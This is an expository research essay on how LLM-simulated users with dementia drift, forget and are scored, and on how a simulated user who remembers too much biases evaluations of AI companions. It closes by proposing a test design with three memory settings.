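A simulated user with dementia may stop asking when her daughter is coming for several reasons. She may be having a good day and remember the answer. Her dementia may have worsened, so that she no longer remembers the visit and has no reason to ask. Or the model may have started behaving like a polite assistant, which seldom asks the same question twice, an unintended change called persona drift. Researchers can't tell from one transcript which explanation is right, but they can find out by running further sessions.

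| Explanation | Later in the same session | Over the next few days | Over several months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good day | She can say when her daughter is coming | The questions return | Good and bad days continue to alternate |
| Decline | She doesn't know about the visit | The questions don't return | She also loses track of other things, such as the month |
| Persona drift | She becomes more fluent and agreeable as they talk | The questions return early in each session, then fade | The same pattern recurs, with no steady trend |

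Drift usually resets overnight because a new session starts with little more than the persona. It can persist if the text carried over from earlier sessions quotes the simulated user's fluent replies, since the model may copy them.

### Why the impairment fades

The persona normally comes at the start of the context, and every turn adds more text after it. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) describe one explanation for drift, attention decay, in which the persona influences each reply less as the conversation grows. They add that training rewards agreeable answers, which may draw a model away from a character who behaves in less expected ways.

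When no human takes part, a model's character may settle into whatever its training reinforced most, according to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026). In a companion test, models usually play both sides. *Back in Style* (2026) warns that a persona stated only in the opening prompt tends to give way to the default assistant voice.

A simulator that drifts towards behaving like an assistant loses the symptoms of dementia, because an assistant speaks clearly and uses what it has been told. If the model is only prompted to forget the visit, it may also start mentioning the visit again as the instruction loses influence. If the software has deleted the visit, drift can make the woman more articulate but cannot restore her memory of it.

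### Measured drift

Leins and colleagues had four models play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Each of the 1,200 conversations had 28 turns, half of them the student's. After every four turns, four model judges rated the student's symptoms in the latest exchange on a scale from 0 to 54. The table shows average ratings for four of the six conditions.

| Correction during the conversation | First rating | Last rating |
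|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 |
| Short reminder to follow the persona | 26.9 | 10.9 |
| Full persona repeated | 26.3 | 13.2 |
| New instruction about the symptoms that had changed | 26.6 | 18.9 |

The reminder and the repeated persona came at fixed points, and sending them only when the ratings had shifted worked no better overall. Their effect was also brief. Ratings rose by 0.8 points on average over intervals with a repeated persona and fell by 5.2 over intervals without one, although the intervals without one include the early fall before any correction. The tailored instruction did best, but the model that wrote it used the same symptom items as the judges, so it may have raised the score more than it improved the simulation.

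A simulated user can also keep reporting the same impairment while showing less of it. In *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026), simulated students with ADHD had conversations of nine exchanges. At three points, a copy of each student filled in a symptom questionnaire, and other models rated the student's recent behaviour. For students with severe symptoms, the questionnaire scores hardly changed, but the behaviour ratings fell by 4.0 points on a 36-point scale.

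The woman might likewise tell anyone who asks that her memory is poor, yet follow the conversation perfectly. *SPASM* (2026) asks the model fixed questions about its persona before each turn and measures how far the answers have moved from the original ones. It asks them in a separate call, so they don't disturb the conversation, but tests like this may miss drift that appears only in behaviour.

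Some of the apparent drift may come from the topic. When fixed questions repeatedly covered lectures, group work and homework, the behaviour ratings fell by only 0.1 points. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues acknowledge that in free conversation, the students may have had fewer occasions to show their symptoms. A companion that asks about yesterday will similarly reveal more forgetting than one that chats about the garden. A developer can separate drift from topic by giving copies of the woman the same memory task early and late in the session.

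In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play fictional characters in longer conversations of over 100 rounds. The characters became less convincing, especially when handling practical requests, and their personality scores moved towards those of the same model without a persona. Even the longest conversations fitted within the models' context windows, so the persona lost influence while its text was still available.

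None of these studies simulated dementia. They suggest which way a simulated user with dementia is likely to drift, but not how fast.

### What *Elder-Sim*'s components added

*Elder-Sim* tries to prevent drift by giving each character more structure. Its researchers tested six characters, three older people and three health workers, adding one component at a time. The basic version had only a prompt with a description and personality scores. The second added memory, and the third added a cognitive model from cognitive behavioural therapy, which links a person's history to her beliefs, and those beliefs to how she thinks, feels and acts in a given situation. The last version used a language model fine-tuned (trained further) on 19,717 examples derived from a survey of older people in China.

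Each character responded five times to each of ten situations, such as loneliness or a move to assisted living. Internal consistency, measured by Cronbach's alpha, is high when different signs of the same trait agree. Test–retest reliability is high when repeated runs give similar personality scores. Role discrimination is the share of cases in which the evaluation distinguished the characters.

| Version | Internal consistency | Test–retest reliability | Role discrimination |
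|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.702 | 0.856 | 83.3% |
| Memory added | 0.706 | 0.871 | 88.9% |
| Cognitive model added | 0.892 | 0.924 | 94.4% |
| Fine-tuning added | 0.940 | 0.958 | 97.2% |

In *Elder-Sim*, memory barely changed internal consistency, while the cognitive model produced the largest gain. The paper concludes that remembering events doesn't determine how a character interprets them. But memory had little chance to affect the results, because the test repeated the same situations instead of simulating successive days.

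The gain from fine-tuning is also hard to interpret. The fine-tuned model had 7 billion parameters and the platform's default had 14 billion, so the last step apparently also switched to a different underlying model. The role-discrimination figures would fit 30, 32, 34 and 35 correct answers out of 36. If the test had 36 questions, fine-tuning added one correct answer.

*Point of Order* (2025) gives some independent support for fine-tuning. It simulated speakers in civic meetings and measured how recognisable each speaker was early and late in a long simulation. Fine-tuning reduced the average change in recognition accuracy from 0.128 to 0.080 and improved the result in 12 of 18 comparisons.

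*Elder-Sim* warns in its limitations that stability may look different in people with cognitive impairment. Its cognitive model could still help in a dementia simulator. For example, a woman who believes she is a burden might apologise whenever she asks for help, whether or not she remembers asking before.

### Measures that penalise forgetting

A simulated user's temperament should have high test–retest reliability, but a simulated user who gives the same account of Monday's conversation on Tuesday and three weeks later is probably remembering too much.

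Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to stop simulated patients with depression from being "instantly cured" after a few turns. They used three measures of consistency. Prompt-to-line consistency is the share of replies that fit the persona. Question-and-answer consistency checks whether answers inferred from the conversation match the persona. Line-to-line consistency compares each reply with all the earlier ones:

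C = (1 / (T − 1)) × Σ min J(rᵢ, rₜ)

T is the number of replies, and the sum runs from the second reply to the last. J is 1 if a judge model rates replies rᵢ and rₜ as consistent and 0 otherwise. The minimum is over all earlier replies, so a reply scores 0 if it contradicts even one of them.

Suppose the woman gives ten replies. In the second, she says, "Thursday at three, how lovely." In the fifth and ninth, she says that nobody has told her about a visit. If the judge treats both statements as contradictions, she scores 7/9, or 0.78. A simulated user with perfect memory would score 1.

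The danger is greater when a measure also serves as a training reward. Abdulhai and colleagues used prompt-to-line consistency this way and raised it by 37.6 per cent for the simulated patients. Rewarding line-to-line consistency could train the simulated woman to remember. Even rewarding prompt-to-line consistency would keep her memory loss at its original severity if the persona never changed. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may penalise justified change and leave consistency across several sessions to future work.

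A dementia test should therefore compare each trait with what it ought to be on that day.

| Trait | Intended change | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Biography | None | The true facts in the test's own record |
| Temperament | None during a test of weeks or months | Her behaviour in earlier sessions |
| Recall | From day to day and over months | Her memory store on that date |
| Orientation to date and place | From day to day and over months | The severity planned for that date |
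| Mood | Within and between days | Recent events and the kind of day she is having |

The woman can lose access to her biography even though it stays fixed. In late dementia, she may be unable to say that she was a teacher, but her occupation in the record shouldn't change to nurse. Keeping her temperament fixed is a simplification, because dementia can change personality.

*Elder-Sim*'s profiles already separate stable attributes from those that depend on the situation, and its database can log each change of belief with its date and cause. A dementia simulator could log planned changes in the same way. Drift corrections should also return the simulator to the severity planned for that day. Leins and colleagues instead used the first rating in each conversation as their target, which could preserve a poor portrayal from the start, and they acknowledge that a stable portrayal is not necessarily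 a valid one.

### Rates of decline

Researchers often measure decline with the 30-point Mini-Mental State Examination. *A systematic review of cognitive decline in dementia with Lewy bodies* reports an average loss of 3.3 points a year in Alzheimer's disease (range 1.8 to 4.9) and 3.4 in dementia with Lewy bodies, which often causes marked fluctuations.

*Acetyl-cholinesterase-inhibitors reconsidered* describes studies in which patients with Alzheimer's disease who weren't taking these drugs, a common treatment, lost about 2.8 to 3 points a year. In *Cognitive Decline in Patients with Alzheimer's Disease and Its Related Factors*, 165 treated patients in Shanghai lost 1.52 points a year. These were different groups of patients, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of treatment.

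The rate of decline also varies between individuals. *NFL strongly correlates with TNF-R1 in the plasma of AD patients* followed 40 people chosen for their slow or rapid decline, and the 20 rapid decliners lost an average of 7 points in two years.

A person who declines by 3.3 points a year loses only about 0.25 points in four weeks, so a month-long companion test should contain almost no visible decline. If the simulated woman steadily recovers or deteriorates during that month, the developer should suspect a fault in the simulator.

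Recall alone is a poor way to check a schedule of decline. The Shanghai patients' delayed recall scores were already near zero at the start, so the tests could not detect further loss. Questions about the date or place may leave more room for change.

### Good and bad days

In *Testing the EQ-HWB-9 with seven-day versus today recall periods in dementia*, Buchholz, Engel and colleagues (2026) asked carers of 74 people to keep diaries for two weeks, comparing the person's health each day with the day before. The carers reported a change in 41 per cent of 908 ratings.

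A simple random rule produces almost the same pattern. Each day has a 12.5 per cent chance of being good, a 75 per cent chance of being ordinary and a 12.5 per cent chance of being bad, regardless of the day before. A change between an ordinary day and a good or bad one counts as "somewhat" better or worse, and a change between a good day and a bad one counts as "much" better or worse.

| Compared with the day before | Carers' ratings | Random rule |
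|---|---|---|
| Much better | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| Somewhat better | 18.7% | 18.8% |
| About the same | 59.0% | 59.4% |
| Somewhat worse | 18.2% | 18.8% |
| Much worse | 2.2% | 1.6% |

(The paper gives 18.2 per cent for "somewhat better", but its count of 170 ratings out of 908 makes 18.7.)

The match doesn't prove that real days are independent, since other rules could produce the same totals. The carers also rated overall health, not memory. Six reported no changes and one reported twelve, so simulated users should differ in how much they fluctuate.

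Simulating dementia with Lewy bodies needs a different rule, such as drawing a new offset for each session instead of each day. In *Understanding the nature and impact of cognitive fluctuations and sleep disturbances*, one carer described about three bad days a week, and others described changes within a day.

The offset should affect more than recall. *Fluctuations of health states in dementia diseases* associates good days with better thinking, more interest and more initiative, and bad days with repetition, poor memory and agitation. *A pilot protocol to assess the feasibility of a virtual multiple crossover* lists poor sleep and recent pain among the causes of variation in cognitive performance. A developer could therefore make some bad days follow a night of poor sleep, which the woman might mention to the companion.

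### A schedule for intended change

The software can combine decline and daily variation in three steps:

M(d) = M₀ − r × d / 365

s(d) = (30 − M(d)) / 30 + e(d)

p(d) = p₀ × (1 − s(d))²

M(d) is the planned examination score on day d, M₀ is the starting score and r is the yearly loss. Severity, s(d), runs from 0 to 1 and includes the daily offset e(d), which is negative on good days and positive on bad ones. The software sets any severity below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1. The last formula gives p(d), the chance that something the woman hears on day d is still in her memory store the next day. The constant p₀ is that chance when severity is 0.

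The illustrative schedule below starts at 21 points, falls by 3.3 points a year, uses offsets of −0.1 and +0.1, and sets p₀ to 0.6. Only the yearly loss comes from patient data.

| Day | Planned score | Retention, good day | Retention, ordinary day | Retention, bad day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.0 | 38% | 29% | 22% |
| 28 | 20.7 | 38% | 29% | 21% |
| 365 | 17.7 | 29% | 21% | 14% |
| 730 | 14.4 | 20% | 14% | 9% |

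With these settings, one bad day lowers retention about as much as eleven months of decline. Real carers also have trouble separating daily fluctuation from decline. In *Carers' interpretation of the recall period and perspective-taking*, some carers ignored ordinary ups and downs and reported only departures from the person's "new normal".

The software can simulate a bad day by making some of the woman's existing memories unavailable until the day is over. It shouldn't delete them, because then she couldn't recall them on good days, and every bad day would add to her decline. If the memories are only set aside, the retention rule applies only to what she has just heard, and older memories follow their own decay rule.

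Before using the schedule, the developer should run the simulation with no yearly loss and no daily offsets. Symptoms that fade during each of these sessions suggest drift or a change of topic. Differences between the sessions come from the model's randomness, which may be considerable. When Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues restarted the same kind of simulated student many times, behaviour ratings varied more for moderate symptoms (a standard deviation of 4.8 points out of 36) than for severe ones (2.6), although these figures also include differences between models and prompts. If the simulated woman varies as much without the schedule as the planned good and bad days would make her vary, the developer can't tell from her behaviour whether the schedule is working.

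## What a companion test misses when the simulated user remembers too much

Suppose a developer runs the companion for two weeks with a simulated woman who remembers every conversation, and the companion scores well. The case for distrusting that score runs as follows:

1. A companion's score depends on how the user behaves.
2. Many people with dementia forget earlier conversations.
3. The simulated user remembers them.
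4. The score is therefore biased for every behaviour that the user's memory affects.

Clinical research supports the second premise, although nobody has measured how often a person with dementia forgets a conversation by the next day. The other premises need checking. The inference to the conclusion also needs checking, because a difference between simulated and real users matters only if it changes how well the companion appears to perform.

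### How much the user affects the score

The developer computes the score from the whole interaction, as *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) describes. The simulated user writes part of that interaction, so remembering too much almost certainly affects the score.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured the effect by replacing simulated customers with people in a test where an AI agent handles requests to an airline and a shop. In the same 165 tasks, 451 people and 31 language-model simulators played the customer. The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of tasks with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, in up to 77.8 per cent of tasks.

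The simulated customers made the agent's job easier by giving complete information early and seldom complaining. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0 per cent of its turns, against 15.3 per cent for people, and only 1.0 per cent of its turns were short, against 29.0 per cent for people. The agent did worse with four models trained to imitate users or people than it did with real people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models' difficulty in following the task instructions. A simulator that lowers the agent's score is therefore not necessarily more realistic.

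These participants played customers in single conversations, so the results may not extend to clinical or social talk. The simulators also differed from people in many ways, so the study can't show how much a better memory alone would raise a score.

In *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) tested companions while changing one feature of the simulated user at a time. Their simulator, which is used in *CompanionBench* (2026), a benchmark for emotional companionship, plays users who hold back personal matters until the companion has earned their trust. Each persona has a list of things it might say, divided into facts, feelings and deep vulnerabilities. In the training conversations, software moved the user through five levels of trust according to the companion's replies. Naming the user's feeling accurately could raise the level,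 while lecturing the user lowered it.

Liu and colleagues ran 12 companion systems with 100 personas in each of seven versions of the test. Repeating the original version with a new random seed moved no companion more than one place in the ranking. Removing each persona's disclosure rules from the simulator's training moved one companion three places, although no companion's score changed detectably. When a general-purpose model played the user from a prompt, every companion's score rose by about 0.52 points, but no companion moved more than two places in the ranking.

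A developer would miss the effect of removing the rules by checking only the scores, and the effect of the prompted model by checking only the ranking. These results support the first premise, but they concern users' willingness to disclose. A user who withholds a fact still remembers it, whereas the woman who has forgotten Thursday's visit could not reveal it even to the most trustworthy companion.

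### What simulated users remember in long tests

Two recent companion tests simulate weeks or years, so they could include forgetting. Neither describes a rule for it.

*Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents TSJ (Theater-Stage-Judge), a framework for looking for harm to children and young adults. Its simulated users are aged 3 to 29 and talk with a companion for 30 simulated days, with up to seven turns a day. A judge model rates the companion's safety from 0 to 4. By day 30, the running average had fallen below the first day's score in 44.4 to 62.5 per cent of trials, depending on the companion's model. A trial that starts at 4 can only stay level or fall. Shen and colleagues conclude that such tests should last at least about 20 days.

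At the end of each day, a model condenses the conversation into a factual description. The next morning, the software retrieves the three descriptions most relevant to the planned scene and the user's current goals. It gives the same three to the companion, the simulated user and the model that writes the scenes. The simulated user therefore remembers only some of her past conversations, but the software selects them by relevance rather than age. If the scene concerned Thursday, the software would probably retrieve the conversation about the visit. Because the companion gets the same memories, the test also can't represent a user who has forgotten something that her companion still knows.

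Like *Elder-Sim*, TSJ keeps feelings separate from events. It stores traits such as separation anxiety as numbers between 0 and 1 and limits each change to 0.2 a day.

*LifeSide* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) covers much longer periods. Its benchmark contains 2,000 personas, with histories that span 24 to 36 months and average about 57 sessions. Models write these histories in advance from a record of the persona's life, relationships and goals, and a critic model discards turns that contradict the record. In most of the tasks, the companion answers questions about the finished history, so no user reacts to its answers. Only the emotional support test includes a live simulated user.

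LifeSide's simulated users often know more than they say. A model first writes a user's hidden thought, then a more guarded remark for the companion to read. LifeSide has no similar step that makes users forget. Its memory tasks also assume that users refer back to shared events, as in "the restaurant we went to last time". A user who had forgotten might instead ask the companion to recommend a restaurant, with no idea that they had discussed one.

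A developer who uses either design to test a dementia companion will get a simulated user with no rule for forgetting. This is not a fault in the original tests, since neither claims to simulate dementia.

### From a better memory to a biased score

The conclusion holds only for behaviours that depend on the user's memory. How a companion responds to the woman's questions about Thursday depends on whether she remembers Monday, but how it responds when she says she has just fallen probably doesn't.

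*KNOWSIM* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence, because it varied what the simulated user knew. Its simulated users work through mathematics problems or ask specialist questions. For each topic, the software keeps a map of concepts and records how well the user understands each one. A good explanation raises the user's understanding of a concept by one level, but only as far as their grasp of its prerequisites allows. Too much difficult material in one turn slows learning.

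They checked the simulator against 705 conversations with people at three levels of knowledge. When one assistant or teaching strategy clearly did better than another with people, it also did better with the simulator in 73 per cent of comparisons for mathematics and 74 per cent for specialist questions. They then used the simulator to compare nine models as assistants. The table shows the average rank of three of these models across four measures.

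| Assistant | With novices | With intermediate users | With advanced users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.25 | 4.75 | 1.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3.25 | 2.50 | 3.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 3.25 | 5.75 | 6.00 |

With novices, all three tied for the best average, but with advanced users, Gemini 3.1 Flash tied for sixth. DeepSeek V4 taught novices the most, while Gemini 3.1 Pro came sixth on that measure. Some of these ranks rest on small differences. For example, advanced users had little left to learn, and their average gains ranged only from 0.3 to 0.7 points.

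A user who has forgotten Monday's news lacks knowledge of her own week, much as a novice lacks knowledge of a subject. If the best assistant depends on what the user knows, the best companion may depend on what she remembers. This is an inference, since Lee and colleagues tested knowledge of a subject, not memory of a conversation. Their simulator even has a rule that prevents a user from forgetting, within a session, anything she has learned.

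A simulated user that remembers too much could also lower a companion's score. If the companion says one day that an event is on Thursday and the next day that it is on Friday, a user with full memory can object, whereas a forgetful one may thank it both times.

### Five cases

The cases below are inferences from clinical findings and from how companion tests work, not results of experiments.

#### Tablets she has already taken

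Suppose a woman takes her tablets at nine in the morning and tells the companion, then asks at eleven whether she has taken them. A simulated user with full memory has no need to ask. If the developer scripts the question, the test shows that the companion can record a dose and report it.

The test doesn't show whether the companion gives a woman with memory loss the same answer about her tablets at 11:20 and at noon, or what it does when she insists she hasn't had them. It also misses a more dangerous fault. A companion that has lost its record might ask her, "Have you taken your tablets today?" The simulated user with full memory always answers correctly, so the question looks like a sensible check. But a woman who has forgotten taking her tablets may say no in good faith and take a second dose.

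#### A husband who has died

A woman with memory loss asks when her husband will be home, though he died four years ago. A simulated user who remembers everything would know he is dead. A test with that user can show how the companion talks with a widow about her grief, but not how it treats a woman who doesn't know she is a widow.

The companion might tell her that he has died, say that he is out, or ask her what he is like. The developer has to decide which answers are acceptable, but the question never comes up in a full-memory test. Such a test also can't show what happens over an afternoon. If the companion tells her the truth at two o'clock and she asks again at twenty past, she may have forgotten the news but still be sad from hearing it. If the companion breaks the news four times, a scorer who judges each answer separately could approve all four.

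Some simulated users should remember the death, like the two bereaved patients Okada and Matsuo describe. Running the case with and without that memory would show whether the companion finds out what the user knows before it answers.

#### Told once that it is a machine

Wu and colleagues say that companions must explicitly tell users that they are AI, but they don't say how often. If a companion does so on the first day, a simulated user with full memory still knows on day 14, so a companion that says it once and one that says it every morning both pass.

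The test shows that the companion made the statement, but not whether the user still knows it. By day 14, the woman may think the voice belongs to her niece. The developer can check by asking a copy of the simulated user who she thinks she has been talking to.

#### Consent given on the first day

On the first day, the woman agrees that the companion may store what she says and share it with her daughter. If the simulated user remembers everything, a developer can test whether the companion asks properly and respects a refusal, but any later objection can only be a change of mind. The developer won't see what happens on day 12, when the woman has forgotten the agreement and is alarmed that her daughter knows about her fall.

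*MeBo Leaves a Piece of You Behind* (Rahman, Nasri and colleagues, 2026) describes a voice companion for older people that lets users inspect, correct and delete what it has stored. The 20 people who tried it were not a group of people with dementia. Someone who has forgotten that the record exists would have no reason to open it, so the companion would have to remind her. A simulation can show how often a companion acts on an agreement that the user no longer remembers, but not whether her earlier consent still counts, which is a legal and ethical question.

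#### "As I told you yesterday"

When a companion mentions an earlier session, a simulated user with full memory can reply, "Yes, of course." The test shows that the companion has found the right conversation, and the reminder may even improve its score. Rahman and colleagues cite research in which references to earlier sessions made people more engaged, although word-for-word repetition made them worry about privacy.

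The test doesn't show how the phrase sounds to someone who doesn't remember yesterday. The woman might think the companion is mistaken, or realise that her memory has failed and stop asking. "Your daughter is coming on Thursday at three" uses the same record without pointing out that she has forgotten. The developer has a reason to prefer that wording only if the simulated user can forget.

### When the user fills the companion's gaps

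Suppose the companion has lost the daughter's visit from its memory store. On Tuesday, it asks the woman whether she has any plans. A simulated user with full memory answers that her daughter is coming on Thursday at three. The companion then talks about the visit correctly for the rest of the session, so the scorer finds no error. The user's answer also lets the companion store the visit again, which repairs the fault for later sessions.

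A simple calculation shows how much this can hide. Let c be the chance that the companion still has a fact and u the chance that the user mentions it before the companion needs it. If the two are independent, the companion appears to know the fact with probability:

c + (1 − c) × u

Suppose, for illustration, that a user who remembers the fact mentions it in time in 80 per cent of cases, and that the full-memory user always remembers it but the forgetful user remembers it in only 30 per cent. Then u is 0.8 for the full-memory user and 0.24 for the forgetful user.

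| | Companion A | Companion B |
|---|---|---|
| Still has the fact | 70% | 40% |
| Appears to know it, full-memory user | 94% | 88% |
| Appears to know it, forgetful user | 77% | 54% |

The real difference is 30 percentage points, but the measured difference is only 6 with the full-memory user and 23 with the forgetful one. Companions may well have poor enough memories for this to matter. In LifeSide, the best system correctly supplied missing details of past events only 41 per cent of the time.

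Developers can reduce the problem by giving credit only for facts that the companion states before the user does. That corrects the recall score, but the user's reminders still help the companion in the rest of the conversation. A companion that knows about the visit only because the woman has just mentioned it may seem more attentive than it would with a real user.

### Training a companion on a user who remembers

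The same simulated users can also be used to train companions. In *E2Sim*, Gong, Yin and colleagues (2026) name training as a possible use of their long-term user simulator, and Lee and colleagues suggest using theirs to provide rewards. In reward-based training, the companion tries different replies, and the software adjusts the model to make higher-scoring replies more likely.

With a simulated user that remembers every session, "Thursday, as we said" works as well as a complete answer and is shorter. If brevity or a sense of shared history raises the score, training will probably make such replies more common. Asking the user to fill in a missing detail will also succeed, so keeping its own records helps the companion less. The companion could learn to rely on users remembering details that its real users forget.

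This, too, is an inference, since none of these studies trained a companion for people with dementia. Zhou and colleagues warn more generally that unrealistic simulators may lead developers to optimise their systems in the wrong direction. Errors in training are harder to correct than errors in testing, because a developer can discount a biased score but has to retrain a companion that has learned the wrong behaviour.

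A companion trained only on users who forget everything might instead introduce itself and explain the whole week every morning, even to people who remember.

### Would the ranking stay the same?

A developer who only wants to choose the better of two companions can accept a bias that raises both scores equally. Liu and colleagues saw nearly this kind of bias when they prompted a general-purpose model to play the user, since every score rose and the ranking hardly changed.

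An equal rise is less likely when the companions depend on the user's memory to different degrees. Suppose that, in the calculation above, Companion B is also warmer and gets ten extra points for it. B then wins 98 to 94 with the full-memory user, but A wins 77 to 64 with the forgetful user.

A developer also can't tell from a ranking whether either companion is good enough. If both answer the question about tablets correctly when the simulated user remembers everything, but fail when she forgets and asks for the fifth time, the higher-ranked companion is still not safe.

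### Would full memory suit a test of attachment?

A simulated user who forgets the companion every night seems unsuitable for testing how a relationship develops. *How AI Companionship Develops* tracked people's responses to a chatbot for four weeks because change may not be steady over shorter periods. Carrying past conversations forward is reasonable when simulating users like those participants, though it still gives the simulated users a better memory than people have.

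For people with dementia, the test has to separate attachment from recall. The woman might become fond of the companion's voice without remembering anything it has told her. A scorer that looks for remarks such as "you were so kind about my sister last week" will measure her memory of events and may miss her fondness. Tracking familiarity as a separate number that can rise and fall, like TSJ's psychological variables, would let the simulated user grow attached while forgetting the conversations. How quickly attachment should grow is unknown, because the experiment on feelings that outlast memory covered only about half an hour.

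### Would a complete reset be enough?

Completely resetting the simulated user's memory between sessions doesn't require assuming how fast she forgets, and it would expose many of the faults in the five cases. If the woman remembers nothing from Monday, the companion can't rely on Monday's disclosure, consent or explanation.

If a reset erases every trace of a visit from the simulated user's memory, she may never ask about it and can't insist that it is on Friday. A reset also favours companions that start from the beginning each time. Rahman and colleagues cite research in which older people rejected patronising conversation, but a simulated user who has been reset can't object that she has heard it all before.

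If the simulated woman forgets too much, the test also misses anything she learns through spaced retrieval and any upset that should last into a new session. She also can't notice a broken promise. Suppose she says on Monday that her daughter mustn't hear about the fall, and the companion tells her daughter anyway. On Tuesday she doesn't object because she has forgotten her request, so a scorer who relies on her reactions will miss the breach.

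### Running the same companion with three memories

A developer can measure the effect of the user's memory by testing one companion with three versions of the same simulated user. One remembers everything, one forgets at a chosen rate, and one remembers nothing from earlier sessions. I found no published companion test that uses this design, so I offer it as a proposal.

The persona, dates, planned events and way of speaking should be identical in all three versions, so that only the woman's memory differs. The companion starts each version with an empty memory store and builds it up during the run, so nothing carries over between versions. Before comparing scores, the developer should check for leaks and confirm that the full-memory user remembers the visit.

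The conversations will diverge as soon as one version asks something that another doesn't, so the developer should compare the same woman at fixed points, such as the mornings of days 2, 7 and 14, rather than turn by turn. At each point, the scorer can check the companion's facts against the test's record, note who mentioned each fact first, and rate how the companion handled repeated questions. Averaging these measures could hide the effect, because a better memory may raise one and lower another.

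| Full memory | Chosen rate | Reset | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | The companion doesn't depend on the user's memory |
| High | Low | Low | The companion relies on shared history, or the user was filling its gaps |
| High | High | Low | The little that the woman retains is enough |
| Low | High | High | The companion contradicts or repeats itself, and only a user who remembers objects |

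To separate the two explanations in the second row, the developer can empty the companion's store overnight and then add a run with the full-memory user. If the companion still scores well on facts about earlier sessions, the user must be supplying them.

The middle version should run at several nightly survival rates, such as the 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 in the earlier example. Three rates and the two extremes make five versions, so testing 30 personas with one session a day for 14 days takes 30 × 5 × 14 = 2,100 sessions. If the difference between two versions has a standard deviation of 20 points across personas, the average difference will have a 95 per cent margin of about 7 points, and a developer looking for a smaller effect will need more personas.

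Some differences in score will appear by chance. Liu and colleagues estimated how large these are by rerunning their original test with a new random seed, and a developer can do the same with each version of the woman. If the full-memory version scores 8 points above the forgetful one but two runs of the same version can differ by 10, the test hasn't shown an effect.

The design measures how sensitive a companion is to its user's memory, but it can't show which simulated woman is most like a real one. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing widely with simulators, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks to check whether the ranking and main conclusions hold. For this companion, those people would need to have dementia and talk with it on several days. The developer could choose the situations in which the three versions differed most, because the choice of simulated memory matters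 there.
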